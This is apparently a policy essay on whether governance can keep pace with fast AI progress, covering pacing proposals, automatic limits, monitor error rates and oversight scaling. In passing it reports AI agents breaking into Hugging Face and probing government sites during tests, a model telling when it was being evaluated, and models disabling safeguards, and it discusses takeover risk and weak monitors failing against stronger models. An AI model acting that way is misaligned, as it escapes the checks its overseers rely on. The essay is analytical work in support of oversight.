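In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in just a few years, which is the reason for thinking AI is different from the telegraph. They ask the reader to imagine the discoveries of the past hundred years arriving in ten. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. At ten times the speed, the gap would have been about eight months, but politicians would have thought no faster about what to do with the bomb. Some of the real gap was spent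 building factories, which AI might not have sped up tenfold. Even a smaller speedup, though, would support MacAskill and Moorhouse's point that people would face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. They also argue that we can't always leave these decisions to later and better AI, because some will have to be made before it exists.

Amodei had made a similar argument about speed in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* imagines a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Because AI systems run faster than brains, "for every cognitive action we can take, this country can take ten". The figure is illustrative. Amodei's definition of powerful AI allows for anything from 10 to 100 times human speed, and he concedes that the physical world, or other software, may slow the systems down. Even a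 tenfold advantage would matter. If hospital staff need four hours to trace and stop a fault, an agent working ten times faster has the equivalent of forty hours to do further damage.

### Nine doublings

The best-known attempt to measure how fast AI is moving comes from METR, the testing organisation. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%. This is the model's time horizon. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. (A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.)

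Estimates of the doubling time vary. Anthropic estimated roughly four months in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026). In "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time doubled every 4.2 months.

The EU's AI Act took a little over three years to pass, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the final vote in May 2024. Call it 36 months. If the horizon doubles every four months, the growth over the life of one such bill is

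2^(36/4) = 2^9 = 512

An agent that could manage a one-hour task when the first draft came out would manage a 512-hour task, or about three months of full-time work, by the time the law passed. The answer depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (average since 2019) | 5.1 | 35-fold |
| 4 months | 9 | 512-fold |
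| 89 days (METR's estimate since 2024) | 12.3 | about 5,000-fold |

The general formula is 2^(L/D), where L is the time it takes to pass a law and D is the doubling time. Halving L has the same effect as doubling D. If lawmakers worked twice as fast, or if AI progressed half as fast, the 512-fold growth would fall to about 23-fold. This is why people who hold this view say that governance must keep pace or development must slow, and many of them want some of each.

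All this is illustrative, partly because task length does not measure danger. An agent can wipe a ward's allergy notes with a script that a person could write in five minutes, while a three-month project to redesign a billing system might harm nobody. A 50% success rate is also well below the reliability that most employers, and some criminals, would want. Finally, the trend has passed the range that the test can measure reliably. METR (May 2026), in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Nine doublings from 16 hours would be 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and METR cannot currently check whether a model can complete tasks that long.

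A law also does not necessarily fall out of date each time the horizon doubles. A rule that a pharmacist must approve every change to a dose works equally well whether an agent's horizon is one hour or a hundred. The history of the AI Act partly eases the worry that law will fall behind and partly supports it. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared halfway through the negotiations. Lawmakers added such rules before the final vote, but they had to improvise a large part of the law to do so.

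### Christiano's case for slowing now

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made modern chatbots possible, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, speaking for himself. In the transcript that he and Wiblin published, he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems would be in charge, and even a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He would put the chance at roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He acknowledges that he has no quantitative model or set of comparable past events from which to derive that estimate.

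Christiano does have evidence about speed. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued in the second lecture that AI had fuelled more progress in mathematics in October than the field had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. This is a substantial concession, because an experiment on a large model needs many chips no matter who designs the experiment. However, AI companies are spending far more to automate their own research than anyone ever spent to automate number theory.

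His argument rests on more than the date, because he also thinks slowing down takes preparation. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes him as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. If a company did notice, and held back a very powerful model for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would steal the model or the techniques behind it. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* adds that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review AI.

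Christiano would therefore slow down now to build the security and oversight needed to slow down more sharply later. If securing a model against theft takes a year, and a model worth stealing is a year away, the work has to start today. Someone who thinks the dangerous model is ten years away can accept this reasoning and still see no hurry, so the disagreement is mostly about timing. But ten years is only enough time for about three laws at the AI Act's pace.

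### The proposals

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the year's first large public call to prepare for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for a pause. They sought an international effort because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

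Some signed with obvious misgivings. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic. The signatories broadly agreed that tools for slowing AI development should exist, but agreed rather little about when to use them.

Amodei signed as well, although in January he had called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued then that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so almost as fast, and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. But in September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up AI research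 and because, in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

Both developments make a slowdown more desirable but not more feasible, and his January objection was about feasibility. His answer to that objection has to come from the plan, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out at length. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they could check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. A company can take the first step alone, but each later step needs the consent of people who have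 more reason to refuse.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use the time for safety research. He says that today's models are far more informative to study than those of 2023. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he rejected earlier calls for a slowdown because models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, so researchers could learn less from them.

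Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, though Musk's support was narrower. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse by a model's customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test and one of the models involved had not been released.

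### What the companies did

The companies' own rules gave little reason to expect restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to its models' capabilities. Semafor (February 2026) reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already written a similar exception in 2025. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

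These clauses are reasonable for each company but bad for everyone collectively. Two companies might both prefer a joint pause, yet each would rather race than pause alone. If each promises to pause only while the other does, then once one stops pausing, the other is released from its promise. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the Asilomar conference of 1975, which did much to keep recombinant DNA research from outpacing safety, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. It suggests that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to.

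Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the summer's incidents. OpenAI (September 2026), in "Path to Astra", describes a two-week halt to one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic (August 2026), in "Improving our alignment and security efforts", reported that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...".

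These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without collapsing, but they are weaker evidence that it will stop when the decision is hard. Rodriguez recounts that evaluators found OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. They told the company that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Anthropic has taken the largest step since October by postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argued that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published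 by WPXI, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its progress on safety is unsatisfactory. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic also waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor, although safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading company. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that each generation of models takes four months to build and doubles the length of tasks that agents can do, and that all work on the next generation stops during the wait. A 14-day wait would cut the growth in task length over three years from 512-fold to about 270-fold, and a 90-day wait would cut it to about 35-fold. The actual effect would be smaller, perhaps much smaller, because staff and older models would keep working.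 The six-week delay would set growth back by about a third of one doubling.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will offset part of the delay. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety and security, and more than a hundred other employees will follow. The reassignment may matter more than the six-week delay, since it changes what the company works on. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Unlike a delay, these limits would restrict how far the technology goes and leave open how quickly it gets there.

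In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the standards that Anthropic holds up for the industry woefully inadequate and points out that by racing to set an example, the company encourages others to race. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* found no sign of a pause in the first days of October, when Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new products. Those launches are weak evidence against a slowdown, because a company can sell existing models while slowing work on the next ones. Still, September's agreement probably hasn't calmed the race.

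### Competition with China

The most common objection is that a slowdown would give China the lead. Amodei accepts this premise. He estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead of that size.

This makes his larger hope look difficult. He wants an extra year or two, but the United States can give up at most about a year of its lead. Democratic countries could therefore gain that much time only if they first lengthened their lead or if China slowed down too. Amodei proposes to try both. He favours restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and protecting models better against theft and copying, and he would also seek an international agreement.

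The two efforts may interfere with each other. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A government has some reason to be suspicious of an offer of cooperation from the people restricting its chips. But there is a precedent for doing both, since the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the years when the two countries negotiated limits on nuclear weapons.

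Defenders of a slowdown can also reply to the objection that, if Christiano is right that the leading companies can't protect their models from theft, a fast American programme may end up supplying its rivals. Time spent on security would then protect the lead rather than waste it. This reply justifies a delay that a company actually spends on security, as Anthropic says it is doing, but not an indefinite one.

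### Checking that anyone has slowed down

Nobody can count AI training runs the way satellites could count missile silos. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), a Greek report on the July statement, lists what an agreement would have to settle: which development would trigger a slowdown, who would certify compliance, and when the limits would end. It adds that developers can train models with infrastructure and inputs that are hard to monitor internationally.

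Even a single company's promise is hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It also objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. But its author found that the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October IPO prospectus. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so he believes there was some delay.

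Amodei's reply is embedded evaluators, and some evidence suggests they could work. In the autumn of 2026, METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. If outsiders can measure an acceleration from inside a company, they can presumably measure a slowdown too. But they can do so only at companies that let them in, so the approach suits American companies that have agreed to it but does not yet address Chinese ones.

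### The cost of delay

Delay also harms people. Amodei hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness for which doctors found a cure a few years later. If that hope is even partly justified, a year's delay could lead to a very large number of deaths. Advocates of a slowdown should acknowledge this plainly, and Amodei mostly does.

Rodriguez replies that slowing frontier development takes nothing away from anyone, because people could keep using today's models, which scientists have hardly begun to exploit. This is true, but it answers only part of the objection, because the cures Amodei worries about delaying may need better models.

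He gives a stronger reply in his June essay. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he thinks AI simulation and analysis could replace some of the slow experiments. If reforms cut two years from the process, a drug that AI discovered a year late because of a slowdown would still reach patients a year early. An opponent could fairly ask for the reforms without the slowdown. The choice then depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much an extra year would reduce that likelihood, and there are no good estimates of either. If a catastrophe would be permanent and a delay would not, even a modest reduction might be worth a year. But that has to be argued case by case, and it would make no sense for a hospital scheduling tool.

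### Washington declines to brake

Most versions of the proposal need the US government's involvement, partly because of antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an October analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement between rival companies to slow down as a restriction of output forbidden by the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Critics had already called September's informal agreement a cartel. Congress could create an exemption, or regulators could set the pace themselves, but if neither happens, the companies' lawyers have good reason to advise against an agreement.

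President Trump refused. According to Alberto, he said, "Whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord instead. "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (Associated Press, September 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor might well catch a company breaking its own rules, but the commitments don't limit how fast the company may develop AI.

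Supporters of a slowdown answer that a refusal in September need not be permanent. The July statement asked for tools to be ready before anyone decides to use them, and governments often change their minds after an accident. This is a fair point about politics, but it is awkward for supporters, who began by warning that governance may come too late if it waits for harm. Their best hope of legislation may now be a survivable harm that is serious enough to get noticed.

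Delaying the next model would give legislatures, evaluators and security teams more time before stronger systems arrive, but it would not slow an agent that a hospital has already installed. Amodei and Christiano would reply that the extra time is for building better monitoring and safeguards, which would help with today's agents too. That depends on whether those safeguards can act at the agent's speed.

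## The view that automatic limits can match the systems' speed

Automatic limits, such as the hospital database's cap of fifty changes an hour, can act at an agent's speed because people set them in advance. People who hold this view accept that no human can follow a fast agent step by step, but they think such an agent can still be governed.

In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim argues that human review of a machine-speed failure can at best explain it afterwards. He therefore wants people to define the rules and thresholds, and separate AI systems to enforce them and escalate serious cases. Kazim runs the AI governance company Holistic AI, so he has a commercial interest in this approach. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) adds an economic reason. Decisions are much rarer than changes, so human effort should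 go into decisions. Checks on individual changes must take less effort as changes multiply, or people will skip them when they are busy.

In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, the engineer Rahul Chandel writes that his team's platform sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, yet every new algorithm waited weeks for legal and compliance review. His title suggests that AI should write its own rules, and one reader objected that governance requires a separation of powers. Chandel replied that he meant software that must follow human rules in routine work such as fraud checks, and that would stop and call a person when a case was hard.

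A preset limit removes most of the human work from response time. If the database in the drug-cabinet example blocks agents from deleting allergy notes, the staff have nothing to trace.

### What software can enforce

Permissions are the bluntest limits. An agent with read-only access can't delete a file, however fast or clever it is. Dave Chatterjee's INFORMS article *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026) recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires. It warns that permissions tend to accumulate, because a capability added for one workflow becomes available in every other task the agent does.

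Caps on rate or spending allow the agent to act but limit how much it can do before people catch up:

Largest number of harmful actions = cap per hour × response time in hours

An agent that makes ten thousand edits a minute can make 2.4 million in the four hours the hospital's staff need to respond. A cap of fifty edits an hour reduces that to 200, even though the staff respond no faster. But the cap doesn't account for how much each edit matters, so even the first could kill somebody. The cap also applies to only one hospital. If four hundred hospitals each set the same cap, a fault in the model they share could still cause 20,000 bad edits an hour, and only somebody with a view of all the hospitals could cap the total.

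Caps can also determine when people get involved. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent does routine work without interruption inside a "declared envelope", and unusual behaviour or mounting costs can trigger a human review.

A delay before irreversible actions lengthens the intervention window instead of shortening the response time. Suppose the records system holds every deletion for six hours. The allergy note is still there when the drug cabinet checks at ten, and a pharmacist can review the pending deletions and cancel the bad ones before three. Delaying new allergy notes would be dangerous, though, so the hospital should delay only deletions.

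An automatic pause, which engineers call a circuit breaker, stops the agent when some measurement exceeds a set limit, for instance when deletions run at ten times their usual rate. Setting the limit too low interrupts harmless work, and stopping the agent can do harm if a hospital ward depends on it. Someone has to decide beforehand what the ward will do in the meantime.

All of these limits work by counting, timing or matching against a list. Another AI system can monitor the agent for actions that take some judgement to recognise, such as merging the files of two patients who share a name. Such a monitor can cover much more than a counter, but it will sometimes be wrong.

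### Five seconds on the futures market

US stock exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts in 1988, before anyone had AI agents. The best-known test of automatic pauses in markets came in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studies the event using records of individual trades and quotes the joint report of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

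At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Volume during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, so the program sold much faster into a falling market. People had also set this rule in advance and software enforced it at machine speed, but it was a bad rule.

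The contract lost 5.1% in thirteen minutes. By 2:45:28 buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. IFM (2011), a study from the Institute for Financial Markets, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. CME Group, which owns the exchange and was describing its own safeguard, put the gain in the first three minutes at more than 40 index points.

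A committee could not have met in five seconds, but none needed to because the exchange had already chosen the trigger and the length of the pause. Buyers needed only enough time to place orders. It is less certain that the pause caused the recovery. The regulators' slides from that month (SEC and CFTC, 2010) date the start of the rebound to the halt, but prices might have recovered without it. Kirilenko and colleagues give a plausible mechanism, in which a pause stops traders from racing to sell ahead of one another and gives buyers time to come forward together. They recommend more short pauses, with an orderly procedure for reopening.

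The halt covered one contract on one exchange. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders elsewhere completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, regulators suspected that the New York Stock Exchange had made matters worse by slowing its own trading when other exchanges did not. The SEC soon approved a rule that, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), required every US exchange to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. If AI companies set limits separately, activity that one company blocks could similarly continue at another.

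A pause also works better against a temporary shortage of buyers than against bad news such as a bank failure, because a short wait won't fix the underlying problem. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the five-second halt had worked well but might be too short after a major event.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

After the flash crash the SEC also required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why with a calculation. A faulty program might send 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to notice, it would have sent

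1,000 × 120 = 120,000 orders, worth 120,000 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

Most of the rule applied from July 2011. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had about 45 minutes of faulty trading and lost more than $460 million as a result. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), this happened because a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight's programmers had moved the code that counted completed trades, so the old function kept sending orders after a customer's order had been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent out millions of orders, which led to four million trades in 154 stocks.

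Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. The e-mails weren't designed as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which set off the old function there too. Knight had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

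The account had a position limit of $2 million. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. If those positions built up evenly, they passed $2 million in the first second. But Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring screen relied on someone watching it, didn't display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

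The flash crash shows that an automatic limit can work when no person has time to act, but a company can be legally required to have such a limit and still lack a working one, as Knight did. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but the review had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The SEC (2013) fined the company $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost, in its first case under the rule. Chatterjee describes the same weakness in companies that use AI agents, which often document kill switches that nobody has tested under realistic conditions. He recommends drills that measure how long it takes to stop an agent, and a drill at Knight might have revealed that its limit wasn't connected to anything.

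### Actions that nobody foresaw

A limit covers only the errors its designers thought of. Knight had capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data. It fixed that system without considering whether other systems could fail in different ways.

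AI agents make this harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that people build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure beforehand. This is a serious objection to a list of forbidden actions, but a much weaker one to a limit on totals. Nobody at Knight foresaw that a function abandoned nine years earlier would start trading, but a working $2 million limit would have stopped it. A permission system that allows only actions on an approved list can also block actions nobody foresaw, though it refuses many harmless requests too.

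However, some harms have no convenient total to cap. An agent may need only one message to persuade a patient to stop taking a drug, and no cap on messages would catch it. Markets are unusually easy to limit automatically because every order has a price and has to pass through an exchange. When an action is harmful because of what it means, a person or system has to read and judge it.

### A million actions a day

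Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. An AI monitor catches 95% of the dangerous actions and also flags 1% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Allowed through | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| **All actions** | **1,000** | **999,000** | **1,000,000** |

If one person can review 200 alerts a day, the company needs about 55 reviewers, compared with 5,000 without the monitor. About 99% of the actions go ahead at full speed. The flagged ones have to wait for a person, because a reviewer can't prevent an action that has already happened.

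More than nine in ten alerts are false, so false alarms determine the size of the staff. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the alerts to 1,949 and the reviewers to ten. Improving the catch rate from 95% to 99% would reduce the misses from 50 to 10 but wouldn't reduce the staff. Whether ten misses are acceptable depends on the actions. A clerk can repair ten bad file merges, but the hospital shouldn't let an agent change doses if it expects to miss ten dangerous changes a day.

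The calculation assumes that reviewers who spend two minutes and 24 seconds on each alert always recognise a dangerous action. Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence that they don't. People who approve one request after another stop reading carefully, a problem called approval fatigue, and they tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They also lose the skills they would need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a machine's failures as it does more of the work.

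Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue could affect a team's safety. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. Turan tested this on 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately difficult. With a capacity of 50 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 72% of the actions let 22% through. More review can therefore make a system less safe. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and nobody has yet measured that curve in people who review agents.

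The same assumptions give alarming results for the 55 reviewers. If each starts fresh every morning with a capacity of 50 alerts, reliability falls to 20% by the ninetieth alert, with 110 still to review, and averages 48% over the day. The reviewers would then approve about 496 of the 950 dangerous actions they see. Including the 50 that the monitor missed, more than half of the original 1,000 would go ahead. The company would need about 219 reviewers to keep everyone within capacity. Real reviewers may tire more slowly, or may make mistakes from the start.

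Reviewers may not agree on which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions in three roles. It rated 87 safe in the "pragmatic" role and 45 in the "cautious" one. AI personas are a poor substitute for people, but a hospital's pharmacists and its billing department could easily disagree as much.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, responding to a US government consultation, both identified approval fatigue as a central weakness. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. This is sensible, but it gives the monitor the added responsibility of deciding which actions those are.

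An overloaded team can also appear to be coping. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure. Failures of the monitor can be just as hard to see. If its catch rate fell from 95% to 50%, daily misses would rise from 50 to 500, but daily alerts would drop only from 10,940 to 10,490, so the reviewers would notice almost no change. To detect the decline, the company would have to plant harmless test cases whose answers it already knew.

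### Weaker systems supervising stronger ones

A monitor may also have to judge an agent more capable than itself, because the newest model is usually the one people trust least. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this with games in which one language model tried to defeat oversight and another tried to stop it. They measured how each side's performance changed with general ability across many pairs of models. They then used the results to calculate how well oversight would work in stages, with a trusted model supervising a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next.

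The researchers measured ability in Elo points, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. When the final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the estimated chance that oversight succeeded was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in a game of hidden identities, 10.0% in a search for flaws hidden in code, and 9.4% in a simulated attempt to contain an AI. The chances were lower still for stronger systems.

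These results come from games between models from 2025 or earlier, and a company can give a real monitor more information and a human to consult. The estimates also vary widely between tasks, so the company may be able to choose forms of oversight that favour the weaker side. But even the best of these works only about half the time, which is too unreliable for an AI monitor to be the only protection against a much stronger system. Developers also report that their own monitors have limits.

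Counters and permissions don't have this weakness. A database can be set to block edits after the fiftieth without any model of how the agent behaves, provided that the agent can't alter or disable the limit. Some models did alter or disable safeguards in tests in 2026. The argument for automatic limits is therefore strongest for simple limits, and weakens as the limits depend more on another system's judgement.

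Adding a second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 5% of dangerous actions would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, or two or three of the 1,000. If both use the same underlying model and miss the same actions, they will still miss 50. Two monitors with unrelated false alarms would also produce more alerts than one, about 20,900 a day, which would take 105 reviewers. Kazim says that AI systems should not monitor themselves and that governance must be independent, but a separate program from a separate department isn't independent in this sense if it has learned the same errors.

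### Who holds the switch

People also turn limits off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything automatically, often with a setting known as "YOLO mode". The alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do to the files. These reports don't show how common YOLO mode is, or how many people use it without trouble, because they include only cases in which something went wrong.

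Carelessness is only part of the reason people switch off approval prompts. A person who can't see what a command will do gains little from reading the prompt, and switching it off saves an afternoon. Fewer and clearer prompts would help, as would limits that don't interrupt the user until something unusual happens, such as a cap on deletions.

It also matters who can remove the limit. The SEC required the broker, with narrow exceptions, to have exclusive control of the checks on its customers' orders, so that a customer in a hurry couldn't loosen them. This was not enough at Knight, because the broker itself was trading and nobody else checked its orders before they reached the market. No trader could remove the exchange's five-second halt. A hospital could similarly give control of an agent's limits to its safety officer, who has less reason to remove them than a billing department with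 a backlog.

Even a limit that stays on can become outdated. The SEC's rule requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year. With yearly reviews, a developer that replaces its model every four months would release at least two of its three new models each year between reviews. Slowing development would give people more time to revise the limits, but they can also choose limits that need less revision. A hospital would have to retest a monitor's 95% catch rate for every new model, but it could keep a ban on deleting allergy notes unchanged.

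## The view that governance need not match the systems' speed

The third group in this dispute thinks much of governance can work without changing as fast as the systems it governs. A ban on deleting allergy notes, for example, can outlast many generations of agents. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform societies.

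Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In the original essay, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but dispute how quickly greater capability affects people. A short doubling time for capabilities therefore doesn't refute their view.

### Invention, application and adoption

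Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application, which they call innovation, turns those methods into products. Adoption begins when people and firms decide to use the products, and spreads only as they change their habits, job descriptions and rules. METR's time horizon measures progress in what models can do, which is much closer to invention than to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, so even an enormous speedup in methods wouldn't directly determine how quickly harm occurs.

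Their historical example is the electric motor. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear rise in productivity, because factory owners gained little until they had rearranged whole buildings around production lines and retrained the workers.

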